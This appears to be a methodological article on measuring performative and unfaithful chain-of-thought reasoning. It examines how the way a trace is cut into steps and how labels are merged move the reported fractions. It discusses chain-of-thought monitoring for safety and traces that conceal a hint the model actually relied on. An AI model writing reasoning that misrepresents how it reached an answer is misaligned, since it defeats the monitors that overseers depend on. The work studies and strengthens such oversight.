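# How the choice of reasoning step changes measured fractions of faithful and performative chain of thought

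## What does a "fraction of performative reasoning" count?

A chain of thought, or reasoning trace, is the text a language model writes while working towards an answer. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Users first got these traces by prompting chat models to think step by step, and the models performed better. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write a long trace before they answer or act.

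Because the trace is in ordinary language, people can read it for signs of what a model is doing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) sets out the safety case for doing so. It describes an automated monitor that reads the trace and flags suspicious or harmful behaviour for developers to block or review. It argues that on hard tasks a model has to use its trace as working memory, since it can't store a long series of intermediate results anywhere else. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning even though they don't need to. In both cases, the paper says, the trace is an incomplete record.

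Monitoring of this kind works to a degree, but that may not last. In the 13 evaluations of OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitors that read the trace did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of unreleased models that many of the properties that monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) forecasts that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they scale.

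Researchers have started to publish the fraction of a reasoning trace that a reader can trust. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, found that about 35% of the steps Kimi-K2.6 writes on the MATH benchmark have almost no effect on its answer. Such a figure depends on the model, on what the researchers count as a step, and on which of several failings they are looking for.

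### Performative, decorative, unfaithful

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) calls reasoning performative when a model keeps writing after becoming strongly confident of its final answer, without revealing that confidence. A performative step therefore reads as deliberation even though the model already appears committed to its answer.

A step is "decorative" if removing or altering it has little effect on the model's answer or its confidence in that answer. Zhao and colleagues, who introduced the term for single steps, contrast decorative steps with "true thinking" steps, which do change the prediction.

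"Faithful" is the oldest and loosest of these terms. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen et al., 2023) adopts Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, under which faithful reasoning "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". An unfaithful trace misrepresents how the model reached its answer.

An invented example helps to keep these apart. Pens cost 3 dollars, Ana buys 4 of them and pays with a 20-dollar note, and a small model has to work out her change. It writes:

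1. Ana buys 4 pens at 3 dollars each.
2. A box of a dozen might be cheaper per pen, but the question gives no such price.
3. So she owes 4 × 3 = 12 dollars.
4. Her change is 20 − 12 = 8 dollars.
5. Wait, let me make sure she paid with a twenty.
6. She did, and 20 − 12 is 8, so she gets 8 dollars.

If the model cannot do the sum without writing it down, and settles on 8 only at the end of sentence 4, then sentence 2 is decorative but not performative. Removing sentence 2 doesn't change the answer, but the model had not yet settled on an answer when it wrote that sentence.

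Sentence 6 can be the reverse, a step that comes after the decision but has a large causal effect. The model has settled on 8 by that point, so the check is performative. But if the sentence is changed to "20 − 12 is 7", the model may well copy that last figure and answer 7. Sentence 5 is probably both performative and decorative. Real self-checks also differ in whether they affect the answer. Zhao and colleagues altered the numbers in the text leading up to a correct self-check. In one trace the model followed the check and returned to the right answer, and in another it ignored an equally correct check and got the problem wrong.

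To illustrate unfaithfulness, suppose instead that the prompt had included a remark that a professor thinks the answer is 8, and the model took its answer from there. Sentences 3 and 4, which look most like real reasoning, would then misreport where the answer came from. Researchers test for this by adding such a hint to the prompt and selecting the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer. They count a trace as unfaithful if it never mentions the hint. *Thought Branches* (2025), which uses this setup, describes unfaithful traces as leaving out causally relevant information.

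Researchers disagree about whether an omission amounts to a misreport. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that any account of a computation spread across a whole network has to leave things out, so a trace that doesn't mention the hint may only be incomplete. They ran the hint test on three small models, and it classified at least 80% of the traces as unfaithful in every combination of dataset, model and hint. They then ran other tests on those unfaithful traces. One replaces the entire trace with an ellipsis and counts the trace as faithful if the answer changes. In many settings more than 20% of the "unfaithful" traces passed this test, and in one setting 60% did. This seems a good reason to always name the test when quoting a faithful fraction.

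*Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) makes a similar distinction between temporal faithfulness, which concerns whether the model keeps writing once its answer is recoverable, and causal faithfulness, which concerns whether the visible steps caused the internal computation. It adds logical faithfulness, which concerns whether the written premises entail the answer. A valid proof that ends with a long restatement does well on logical faithfulness but badly on temporal faithfulness. Lanham and colleagues had already pointed out that reasoning written after the conclusion is fixed can still be faithful. A model that has its answer early may go on to give its real reasons.

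It is unclear how often performative steps are also decorative. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced the text of steps written after the model had apparently committed to an answer, and final accuracy changed by only 0.002, which suggests that most performative text is also decorative. Zhao and colleagues, however, found that later steps have more causal effect on average than earlier ones, and performative text is likely to be concentrated in later steps. Both findings could be right, because the two groups used different models and alterations, and Li and colleagues measured accuracy while Zhao and colleagues measured confidence. Even so, the findings rule out using one label as a substitute for the other.

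### Cutting, labelling, aggregating

Measuring a fraction of performative reasoning requires choosing how to split the trace into steps, how to label each step, and how to combine the labels into one number.

Segmentation, or cutting the chain of thought into steps, usually gets the least attention. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) says that this literature defines a step informally, as a continuous stretch of text between line breaks or punctuation marks. Depending on the study, a step can be a sentence, a paragraph or something in between.

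Labels come from three sources:

- Judges, either people or language models, read the trace and label each step from its wording.
- Internal readouts estimate the model's current answer from its activations, the numbers inside the network as it writes. Researchers either train a small classifier for this (a probe) or use the logit lens, which converts the network's intermediate states directly into probabilities for the next word.
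- Interventions change the text and record what happens to the answer. Researchers may delete a step, alter its numbers, or cut the trace short and make the model answer at once, which is known as forced answering.

Measuring timing requires readouts or forced answering, and measuring causal effect requires altering the text. Judges are used for every kind of question, and their task is the hardest because the text may not contain the information they need. Du and colleagues give an example from a competition geometry problem, in which the model's reasoning raises a doubt about the problem setup and later another about the coordinates of a point. The two doubts look equally important in the text. The researchers had the model continue many times from just before and just after each doubt, and counted how often it reached its original answer. That rate did not change after the first doubt,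 but rose from about 52% to about 94% after the second.

The measured fraction can change a lot depending on the source of the labels, even when the model stays the same. On a programming benchmark, Parekh and Goyal's probe classified 73% of their baseline model's traces as faithful, while a GPT-4.1 judge applying a written rubric to 100 traces classified 49% as faithful. The probe was meant to detect text written after the model had committed to an answer, while the judge used the rubric's description of faithfulness, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that either made mistakes.

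Aggregation looks trivial by comparison. In the simplest version each step counts once:

performative fraction = steps labelled performative ÷ all steps

In the pen example, two of the six sentences come after the model has settled on an answer, so the fraction is 2/6, or 33%. If a second researcher treats the recheck, sentences 5 and 6, as a single step, the fraction drops to 1/5, or 20%. A third researcher joins sentence 4 to the recheck as well, creating a mixed step that contains both the calculation that settles the answer and the text that follows it. If the researcher labels that step by its opening, the fraction is 0/4, or zero. The text and the point at which the model settles are the same in all three cases. Segmentation sets the denominator, and it also changes the numerator because it determines how much text each label covers.

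Published formulas add their own conventions. Parekh and Goyal define the commitment point *c* as the first step after which forced answering produces the correct answer. For a trace of *T* steps, their performative ratio is (*T* − *c*) / (*T* − 1). They divide by *T* − 1 because the earliest possible commitment is at the end of step 1, and a trace that commits there should score 1. (For a one-step trace, they divide by 1 to avoid dividing by zero.) The pen trace scores 2/5, or 40%, by this rule, compared with 33% by the plain count. A trace that never yields the correct answer gets a ratio of zero. Parekh and Goyal warn that such a zero does not mean the trace is faithful, but a reader who sees only an average cannot identify those traces.

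The denominator may be whole traces instead of steps. When Parekh and Goyal evaluate their models, they switch from this ratio to a probe-based one, and their "faithful fraction" is the share of traces in which the probe flags nothing. On tool-use tasks, where a trace has several planning blocks, the baseline model has a performative ratio of 0.527 and a faithful fraction of 0.029. The two don't add up to one because the ratio averages over blocks within each trace, while a single flagged block excludes a trace from the faithful fraction.

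Li and colleagues compared a logit-lens readout with the text at every step and found that in 61.9% of steps, the two agreed on whether the model had reached its answer. They also report that in 58.0% of mismatches, the text continues after the model has committed to an answer. This figure is a share of mismatch detections, and one step can set off several detectors, so it does not mean that 58% of the reasoning is performative.

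### From whole traces to single steps

These issues mattered less in early work. Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks. They cut each trace off after every sentence and checked whether the model already gave the answer it would give at the end, then used the results to calculate a score for each task. In other experiments they inserted a mistake, reworded the trace or replaced it with dots. The trace changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three of the easier tasks, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. The traces were also short, averaging four sentences.

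Since 2025 the work has moved to single steps. *Thought Anchors* (2025), an early argument for working sentence by sentence, compared the model's final answers when it wrote a given sentence with its answers when it wrote one of different meaning, over 100 continuations. A small number of sentences, typically ones that plan or backtrack, had an outsized influence. Zhao and colleagues and Li and colleagues both say they study single steps because a monitor can't tell from a verdict on a whole trace which parts of it to believe.

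Reasoning traces have since grown longer. When Du and colleagues split the output of a small Qwen3 model at blank lines, they got dozens of steps per answer with thinking mode off and hundreds, sometimes more than a thousand, with it on. Researchers use a rule or another model to split traces this long.

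## How are reasoning traces cut into steps?

*TRACES* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi et al., 2026) surveyed how earlier papers had divided the output of reasoning models into steps and found no consensus. Most methods use one of four approaches. Some cut a trace at the ends of sentences, some at the blank lines between paragraphs, and some at words or labels that tend to open a new thought, such as "wait", "therefore" or "Step 2". The rest use a language model to cut the trace where the meaning changes.

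An invented trace shows how much depends on the choice. A model has to work out what the petrol for a 240 km trip costs, and writes:

> The car uses 6.5 litres per 100 km, and the trip is 240 km.
>
> So the petrol needed is:
>
> 6.5 × 2.4 = 15.6
>
> At 1.50 euros per litre, the cost is 15.6 × 1.50 = 23.40 euros. Wait, does that include the way back? The question gives approx. 240 km in total, so yes. Hmm, let me check the sum. 15 × 1.5 = 22.5 and 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, which makes 23.4.
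>
> The answer is 23.40 euros.

| Where the rule cuts | Pieces |
|---|---|
| At every full stop, question mark or exclamation mark | 23 |
| At the same marks, if a space or the end of the text follows | 8 |
| At those sentence ends and at line breaks | 10 |
| At blank lines | 5 |
| At blank lines that follow a sentence end | 3 |
| Before "wait", "alternatively" or "hmm" | 3 |
| Before those words or "so" | 5 |
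| Where the purpose changes, by hand | 6 or 4 |

A person who divides the trace by purpose might find six steps: the set-up, the calculation of litres, the calculation of cost, the check on the distance, the check on the sum and the final answer. Someone else might join the set-up to the first calculation and treat the two checks as one, which leaves four steps.

Two rules can cut a trace into the same number of steps but in different places. The rule that needs a sentence end before the blank line cuts after the first paragraph and before the last. The marker-word rule cuts before "Wait" and before "Hmm". Both produce three steps, but they share no boundaries. Their boundary F1, which measures from 0 to 1 how well the boundaries of two segmentations match, is therefore 0.

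### Sentences

The simplest sentence splitter cuts at every full stop, question mark and exclamation mark. This fails on mathematical text because the splitter also cuts numbers at their decimal points, which adds 15 false boundaries to the petrol trace.

Requiring a space or the end of the text after the mark removes those errors and leaves eight pieces. The rule still splits after "approx." and after the "2." that opens an item in a numbered list. It also joins calculations that should be separate. The calculation of the litres is on its own line with no full stop, so the second piece runs from "So the petrol needed is" to "23.40 euros" and contains two calculations. A block of code can end up as one very long piece, because full stops in code rarely have a space after them. If line breaks also count as boundaries, the equation gets its own piece, but a 30-line program becomes 30 steps.

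Splitting a trace into sentences takes very little compute, but the experiments that follow can take a lot because many of them, like those in *Thought Anchors*, repeat a procedure for every step.

Another objection to treating each sentence as a step, from Belkhiter and colleagues, is that a step in complex mathematical reasoning usually takes several sentences. One sentence can also contain several operations. In the petrol trace, the sentence that checks the sum includes two multiplications and an addition.

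### Paragraphs

Splitting at blank lines is the most common method. Belkhiter and colleagues call it the most widely adopted, and Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, say that the vast majority of work uses it. A program cuts the trace wherever it finds two newline characters in a row (a "double line break"). This is convenient because reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ put line breaks between their thoughts without being asked. The rule can also run while the model is still writing, which Belkhiter and colleagues need because their system labels each step as it arrives and stops the model once the labels suggest that it has its answer.

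The paragraphs this rule produces are short. In Belkhiter and colleagues' data, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote an average of 14 steps per problem on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, 95 on the harder MATH500 and 469 on problems from the AIME competition. The average step stayed between 28 and 37 tokens on all three, or a sentence or two, so the number of steps mostly depends on the length of the trace. Labelling time also grows with the number of steps. GPT-4o-mini took about 0.85 seconds per step, or nearly seven minutes for an average AIME trace.

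Displayed equations are a common source of bad cuts. In *STEPWISER*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) show a solution by a small Qwen model that puts blank lines before and after each equation. "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" becomes one step and the equation it introduces becomes the next. The blank-line rule cuts the simplification of one term, which they regard as a single step, into at least five pieces. In the petrol trace, "So the petrol needed is:" also counts as a step, even though it contains no reasoning to test.

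Wang and colleagues list other ways the rule fails. A blank line may fall in the middle of code, a multi-line derivation or a list of cases. The rule also depends on formatting habits, so a model that uses single line breaks, or few of any kind, gets far fewer steps for the same reasoning. A paragraph may also contain several reasoning moves. In the fourth paragraph of the petrol trace, the model calculates the cost, questions the distance and checks the arithmetic, so any single label will be wrong about some of the text.

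Wang and colleagues' own rule cuts at a blank line only if the text before it ends with a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. They adopted it because it works better on code and algebra, where lines often end without punctuation. In the petrol trace, it rejoins the equation to its introduction, but the equation doesn't end with a full stop either, so the rule also attaches the whole next paragraph. The middle piece now contains both calculations and both checks.

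### Do blank lines mark changes of meaning?

Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, tested the blank-line rule on two training datasets, s1K-1.1 and OpenThoughts3. They took 20 traces from each dataset and picked 10 double line breaks in each trace. Three language models judged, by majority vote, whether the text just before each break and the text just after it formed a continuation or a transition. For comparison, the models made the same judgment about the beginning and end of the piece leading up to the break. Each passage was about 35 tokens long.

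The judges found a transition across 33.5% of the breaks in s1K-1.1 and 28.0% of those in OpenThoughts3. Inside the pieces, they found a transition in 2.5% of cases for s1K-1.1 and 1.0% for OpenThoughts3.

A transition is 13 times as likely at a break as inside a piece in the first dataset, and 28 times as likely in the second. Blank lines are therefore a good place to look for changes of meaning, and the pieces between them seldom change subject halfway. But about two thirds of the breaks in s1K-1.1, and nearly three quarters in OpenThoughts3, are not transitions, so Hwang and colleagues call the double line break a simple and reliable proxy and not an exact rule.

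So the blank-line rule makes unnecessary cuts much more often than it misses necessary ones. It cuts traces in s1K-1.1 into 234 pieces on average. If the 200 sampled positions are typical, joining pieces wherever the text merely continues the same step would leave about 79 steps per trace, a third as many.

The low figures inside pieces may slightly overstate how well the rule works, because a passage of 35 tokens is about as long as a whole piece in many traces, and the two ends of a short piece have little room to differ. The result also depends on how large a shift the three judges required before calling something a transition.

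Cutting a trace into too many steps can distort a measured fraction if the extra boundaries fall unevenly, as they probably do. Evenly spread boundaries would increase the numerator and denominator in proportion, leaving the fraction unchanged. But if a model surrounds its equations with blank lines and writes its self-checks as running prose, splitting at blank lines produces many steps for the calculation and few for the checking. The step count then understates how much of the trace is checking.

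Hwang and colleagues found some practical evidence that the pieces are still useful units. They trained a small model to imitate a larger one and left the middle 20% of each trace out of the training signal. The average score on three benchmarks rose from 61.2 to 63.4 when they left out whole pieces, but only to 61.9 when they left out the middle 20% of tokens regardless of where pieces began. They conclude that steps are the more natural unit for removing redundant text. This training result doesn't show that each piece holds exactly one thought.

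Researchers can also check whether a finding depends on the segmentation rule. In *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, Gwak, Son and Kim (2025) split traces at double line breaks, measured the model's average uncertainty within each step, and compared correct and incorrect solutions. They report that their findings hold under other segmentations as well. Such a comparison is partly protected from segmentation errors, unlike a fraction reported for a single model, because the same rule cuts both groups of traces and many of its errors affect both and can cancel out.

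### Marker words and step labels

Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025), in *Beyond the Last Answer*, wanted to cut traces where a model pauses, reflects or changes direction. They listed words and phrases that often signal such a moment, including "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm", and used pattern matching to find them. Each marker begins a new piece, and a trace with no markers stays whole.

This suits their purpose, which was to restart the model from each turning point and see which answer it reached. It is less suitable for measuring fractions, because it cuts some kinds of text much more finely than others. In the petrol trace, the first step contains the whole solution, up to the first appearance of the answer, and the other two steps each begin with a check. Marker words introduce reconsideration more often than straightforward calculation, so the rule will tend to inflate the share of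 steps that consist of reconsideration.

The step count also depends on which marker words are on the list. Adding "so" to the three markers in the petrol example creates a cut before "So the petrol needed is", which seems reasonable, but also one in the middle of the sentence that ends with "so yes". "Therefore" is less common in casual phrases, but models differ in how often they use it. Marker words also don't have a stable meaning. Gwak and colleagues looked at "But", "Alternatively" and "Wait" and found, contrary to their intuition, that correct traces may contain more of them than incorrect ones.

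Other rules split the trace at explicit labels such as "Step 1" and "Step 2". Xiong and colleagues say that splitting at these labels, like splitting at double line breaks, often produces segments that are neither complete nor self-contained. Label-based rules are also useless when a model doesn't number its steps.

Researchers can ask the model to write a special marker between its thoughts. Belkhiter and colleagues consider this unreliable, because models aren't trained to do it and the request itself can cause mistakes. It also adds tokens, and the researcher ends up measuring a trace written under an extra instruction. Belkhiter and colleagues also discuss cutting the trace where the model is uncertain about its next token. This needs access to the model's internals, and they report that the cuts often fall between equations.

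### Asking a model to find the steps

A language model can split a trace using information that a fixed rule ignores. It can avoid a break after "approx.", keep an equation with its introduction, and divide the fourth paragraph of the petrol trace at the two points where its purpose changes. Researchers usually give the model the trace and instructions, and have it copy the trace with markers at the step boundaries.

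Xiong and colleagues' instructions are among the more explicit. Each piece should serve one clear objective, such as setting up an equation or carrying out a self-contained calculation, and its reasoning should be continuous. A new piece should begin when the work enters a new phase, such as when the model moves from solving for a variable to verifying the answer. These rules exclude many bad cuts, but they still allow both the six-step and the four-step reading of the petrol trace.

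Wang and colleagues considered this approach but rejected it for two reasons. The first was that the boundaries change when the same model segments the same trace again. Models usually generate text by sampling, so where two ways of dividing the trace are about equally good, the choice can vary between runs. The model also sees its earlier boundaries when it places the next one, so an early difference can change later boundaries.

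Their second and more important reason was that the model may alter the trace while copying thousands of tokens. It may correct a slip, tidy a formula or leave out a repeated line. Even a few such edits, though harmless for most purposes, are serious in a study of performative reasoning, because the model is most likely to drop repetition and filler, which the study is trying to count.

### Making the pieces rebuild the trace

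One remedy is to require an exact partition, in which the pieces, joined in order, reproduce the original trace character for character. Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*, made this the main rule of the prompt they gave GPT-5.4 to segment traces from two versions of a 15-billion-parameter model. The prompt forbids gaps, overlaps and edits. Filler, transitions and repetitions must stay, either inside the nearest step or as steps of their own. The segmenter must continue past the first final answer, because traces often go on to check and restate it, and must include the last step even if it breaks off mid-calculation.

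A model may not follow the instruction, but a program can easily check the result by joining the pieces and comparing them with the original. Xiong and colleagues used this check after having a 70-billion-parameter Llama model segment each solution eight times. They kept only the segmentations that reproduced the text exactly and followed the required format.

Pardinas and colleagues' prompt also makes an exception for traces that the segmenter cannot fully cover in one response. In that case, the segmenter should return as many steps as it can, starting from the beginning. Any text lost this way comes from the end of the trace, where the model is most likely to have already settled on its answer.

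An exact partition preserves the text, but the boundaries can go anywhere. Every row of the table above is an exact partition of the petrol trace. Pardinas and colleagues' prompt tells the segmenter to use its judgment about where steps end and sets no limit on their number. They found that after reinforcement learning, the model wrote about as many steps per trace as before, but its steps were roughly 35% shorter on correct responses. They conclude that training made the model express each step more concisely. That may be right, but a segmenter that tends to divide any solution to a given problem into a similar number of pieces would produce the same pattern, however the reasoning had changed.

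Aichberger, Goliński and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems*, found a way to stop the model from copying the trace at all. Their procedure has three stages:

1. A program cuts the trace into small fragments, at line breaks and at any full stop, question mark or exclamation mark that has a space or the end of the trace after it.
2. The program shows the fragments to a language model one at a time. After each fragment the model produces a single token, which the program reads only as a decision about whether a new step begins there.
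3. The program joins the fragments between boundaries, using the original text.

Every step consists of unaltered fragments, so joining the steps always reproduces the trace exactly. The procedure also takes the model's most likely token each time instead of sampling, which removes the main cause of variation between runs. It takes little compute because the model generates one token per decision and can reuse its earlier processing of the text. The petrol trace has ten fragments, so there are nine places where a boundary can go. The model could rejoin "approx." with "240 km" and the equation with its introduction.

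It could not, however, divide a long sentence that contains two moves, because boundaries can only go between fragments. The prompt also encourages small steps by telling the model that each sentence usually forms one step and that it should insert a boundary whenever it is in doubt. Aichberger and colleagues wanted early steps at which to try a different approach, so they stopped after ten steps and treated all the remaining text as one more. Anyone using the procedure to count steps would need to change that limit, because a trace of 200 steps would count as 11.

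### Training a model to segment itself

Xiong and colleagues also trained models to mark the steps in their own reasoning as they write it. They had two small Qwen models solve 20,000 mathematics problems 16 times each and kept up to four correct solutions per problem. The Llama model segmented these solutions, and the researchers then fine-tuned each Qwen model on the segmentations that passed the reconstruction check.

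They used larger steps for two reasons. They were training a judge to decide whether a step contains an error, and an equation without its explanation gives the judge little information. Fewer steps also take less computation to label. To label a step, they had the model complete the solution 16 times from that point and counted how often it reached the right answer. Even with the larger steps, this took about 14 days on eight A100 processors for the 7-billion-parameter model.

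| Model | Segmentation | Steps | Tokens | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Blank lines | 9.6 | 687 | 44.2% |
| The same, after training | Its own | 6.0 | 714 | 44.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Blank lines | 9.9 | 733 | 73.3% |
| The same, after training | Its own | 6.8 | 768 | 73.3% |

The number of steps fell by 38% for the smaller model and 31% for the larger, while accuracy hardly changed. Dividing tokens by steps shows that the average step grew from about 72 tokens to 119 in the smaller model and from 74 to 113 in the larger. The trained models wrote new solutions, so this doesn't quite compare two ways of cutting the same text. But the new solutions were only 4% or 5% longer, so most of the difference must come from the segmentation.

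These solutions are short, and the models are not recent reasoning models. Xiong and colleagues note that for most open models that reason at length before answering, splitting a trace at blank lines gives more than 150 steps of about 30 tokens each. They expect self-segmentation to help more with those models, but lacked the computing resources to try it. They also trained only on correct solutions, so the method may work less well on traces that wander or contradict themselves. The fine-tuning also changes the model, which is a problem for anyone who wants to measure an existing one.

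### What gets removed before counting

After cutting a trace into steps, researchers may discard remarks that contain no reasoning, such as "let me check", or very short sentences, on the grounds that these are often splitting errors. This changes the denominator of the measured fraction and often the numerator too.

The petrol trace has eight sentence pieces. If the model settles on its answer when it first writes "23.40 euros", at the end of the second piece, the six later pieces count as performative, and the performative fraction is 6/8, or 75%. A filter that drops pieces of fewer than six words removes "The question gives approx.", which is a splitting error, but also "The answer is 23.40 euros.", which is a correctly split sentence. The fraction is then 4/6, or 67%. If the researcher also drops "Hmm, let me check the sum." as a remark without content, the fraction falls to 3/5, or 60%.

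If *P* of *N* steps have a label, and a filter removes *d* steps of which *p* have the label, the labeled fraction changes from *P*/*N* to (*P* − *p*)/(*N* − *d*). It stays the same only if the removed steps have the label at the same rate as the rest. In a study of performative reasoning, short remarks and restatements probably have the label at a different rate, because many of them accompany self-checks and repeated answers.

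Pardinas and colleagues' results show how large the effect could be in real traces. They kept every step but labeled those that restate an earlier result or add nothing new as "non-productive". These made up 21.4% of steps before reinforcement learning and 14.2% after it. Over the same training, the share of steps that verify a result rose from 5.3% to 8.1%, a relative increase of 53%. If they had dropped the non-productive steps first, the verification share would have risen from 6.7% to 9.4%, a relative increase of only 40%, so part of the reported rise reflects the decline in non-productive steps.

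Steps that the judges cannot agree on raise the same issue. Hwang and colleagues had three models sort steps by function. They counted steps with no majority label in the denominator and reported them as a separate category. These were 1% to 5% of the steps in each part of the trace, so leaving them out would have made little difference. The share could be much larger with a vaguer label.

Selecting which steps to keep can also determine the measured fraction entirely. Under one of Xiong and colleagues' labelling methods, 70.2% of the smaller model's steps counted as correct. A judge trained on those steps could score well by approving nearly everything, so they discarded correct steps until there were equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones. This improved the judge, but it made the share of correct steps in the training set 50%, regardless of the original share.

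## What happens to labels when steps are merged or split?

When a researcher switches from sentences to paragraphs as the reasoning step, some paragraphs contain both faithful and performative sentences. Each paragraph still counts as one step, so the researcher needs a rule for giving it a single label.

### Rules for a mixed step

Four rules cover most of the possibilities:

- Under "any", a step is performative if at least one sentence in it is performative.
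- Under "all", a step is performative only if every sentence in it is.
- Under "majority", a step is performative if more than half of its sentences are.
- Under "dominant function", a judge decides what the step is mainly for and labels it accordingly.

Suppose a chain of thought has twelve sentences in four paragraphs, labeled PPF, FFP, PPP and FFF. P marks a performative sentence and F a faithful one, meaning one that passes whatever faithfulness test the study uses. Six of the twelve sentences are performative, so the performative fraction is 50% when each sentence counts as a step.

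| Rule | PPF | FFP | PPP | FFF | Performative paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | P | P | P | F | 75% |
| All | F | F | P | F | 25% |
| Majority | P | F | P | F | 50% |
| Dominant function | P or F | P or F | P | F | 25%, 50% or 75% |

The gap between the results of the "any" and "all" rules always equals the share of mixed steps, here two out of four. If a study reports mixed steps as a separate category (25% performative, 25% faithful, 50% mixed), readers can calculate both results.

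"Dominant function" is hard to define precisely because it doesn't depend on counting. The PPF paragraph might have two sentences that restate an earlier result and one that solves the problem. Most of its sentences are performative, but a judge could reasonably say that its main purpose is to give the solution. A study in which a judge gives each step one label, with no instructions for mixed steps, is probably using some version of this rule.

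The best rule depends on what the labels are for. The "all" rule is better for deleting performative text, because deleting every paragraph labeled performative under "any" would also remove three faithful sentences. The "any" rule is better for finding all the performative text, because "all" misses three of the six performative sentences.

The majority rule gives the same 50% as the sentence count only because of how the performative sentences happen to be distributed across the paragraphs. If the paragraphs were PPP, PFF, PFF and PFF, half the sentences would still be performative, but the majority rule would give 25%. With PPF, PPF, PPF and FFF, it would give 75%. The rule also needs a tie-break for paragraphs with an even number of sentences.

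When a paragraph is split into sentences, its label doesn't show which sentences it applies to. The simplest solution is to give every sentence its paragraph's label. With the majority labels from the table, six of the twelve sentences get a P, which gives the correct fraction of 50%. But two sentences, the F in PPF and the P in FFP, now have the wrong label, and the fraction is correct only because these two errors cancel out.

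### How far the fraction can move

Suppose that each sentence is performative with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that every paragraph has *k* sentences. The probability that a paragraph has no performative sentence is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the expected fractions are:

performative under "any" = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

performative under "all" = *p*^*k*

For three sentences, the majority rule gives 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

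| Performative sentences | Sentences per paragraph | Any | All | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 | 49% | 0.8% | 10% |
| 20% | 5 | 67% | 0.03% | 6% |
| 50% | 3 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 50% | 5 | 97% | 3% | 50% |
| 80% | 3 | 99% | 51% | 90% |
| 80% | 5 | 99.97% | 33% | 94% |

As paragraphs get longer, the fraction labeled performative moves towards 100% under the "any" rule and towards zero under the "all" rule, whatever the fraction of performative sentences was. The "majority" rule moves the fraction further from 50%, so a minority of performative sentences becomes a smaller minority of paragraphs, and a majority becomes a larger majority.

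Real labels are unlikely to be independent. A model that starts rechecking its answer often continues for several sentences, so performative sentences come in runs. Runs make mixed paragraphs rarer, so the rules give more similar fractions.

If the sentence after a performative one is also performative with probability *a*, and the sentence after a faithful one is also faithful with probability *b*, the fraction under "all" becomes *p* × *a*^(*k* − 1) and the fraction under "any" becomes 1 − (1 − *p*) × *b*^(*k* − 1). When half the sentences are performative and *a* and *b* are both 0.9, three-sentence paragraphs give 40.5% under "all" and 59.5% under "any". Independent labels would give 12.5% and 87.5%.

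If a trace switches only once, from faithful to performative, at most one paragraph can be mixed. The fractions measured under the "any" and "all" rules then differ by at most 2.5 percentage points in a trace of 40 paragraphs, but they can differ by 20 in a trace of five.

Some evidence suggests that commitment-based labels follow this pattern. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) used forced answering after every sentence and recorded the model's confidence. In 3,119 traces that gpt-oss-20b wrote on MATH-500, the largest single-sentence jump in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. In all three models they tested, confidence then stayed high until the end of the trace.

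The method somewhat favours this result. It defines the boundary as the largest jump, so every trace has exactly one. It also excludes traces where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, or where reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5, which leaves the traces most likely to show a clear jump. Still, if most traces follow this pattern, the choice of merging rule has little effect on performative fractions in long traces and a larger effect in short ones.

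Labels based on causal effect can be far more scattered, because an aside that doesn't affect the answer may sit between two calculations that do. Du and colleagues call a step consequential if, given their samples, there is at least a 95% probability that the step changes the model's chance of reaching its final answer by more than 10 percentage points. On their mathematics test set, only 1.8% of the steps from a small Qwen3 model with thinking mode off were consequential. They then apply the "any" rule to whole responses, counting a response as consequential if at least one of its steps is. Nearly all responses to AIME problems are consequential under this rule, but fewer are for the easier GSM8K and MATH500 problems.

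A reader could conclude from the step figure alone that the reasoning hardly matters, or from the response figure for AIME alone that it nearly always does. Du and colleagues plausibly attribute the difference between datasets to difficulty, since a model needs its reasoning more on hard problems. Length alone could also produce a gap of this kind, because responses to hard problems tend to have more steps. If 1.8% of steps were consequential everywhere, independently of each other, 22% of 14-step responses would contain at least one consequential step, compared with 84% of 100-step responses.

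Du and colleagues also used the response measure to compare answers to the same kind of question with and without a hint. They gave a small Qwen3 model 100 moral dilemmas, and 58% of its ordinary responses had at least one consequential step, compared with only 15% when the prompt suggested an answer. Question difficulty can't explain this gap, although a difference in response length could contribute to it.

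### Merging to save computation

Researchers sometimes merge steps because testing them all would take too much computation. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) limits each trace to 100 steps. In longer traces, it joins neighbouring steps into groups of nearly equal size. For example, a trace of 140 steps becomes 60 single steps and 40 pairs.

The merging happens before any scoring, so there are no labels to combine. But the amount of text in a step then depends on the length of the trace. A trace of 80 steps stays as it is, while one of 469 steps is merged into groups of four or five. If 20% of the original steps in both traces were performative, independently of each other, and a judge followed the "any" rule, the short trace would score 20% and the long one about 65%. A comparison of easy and hard problems could therefore show a large difference caused entirely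 by the cap.

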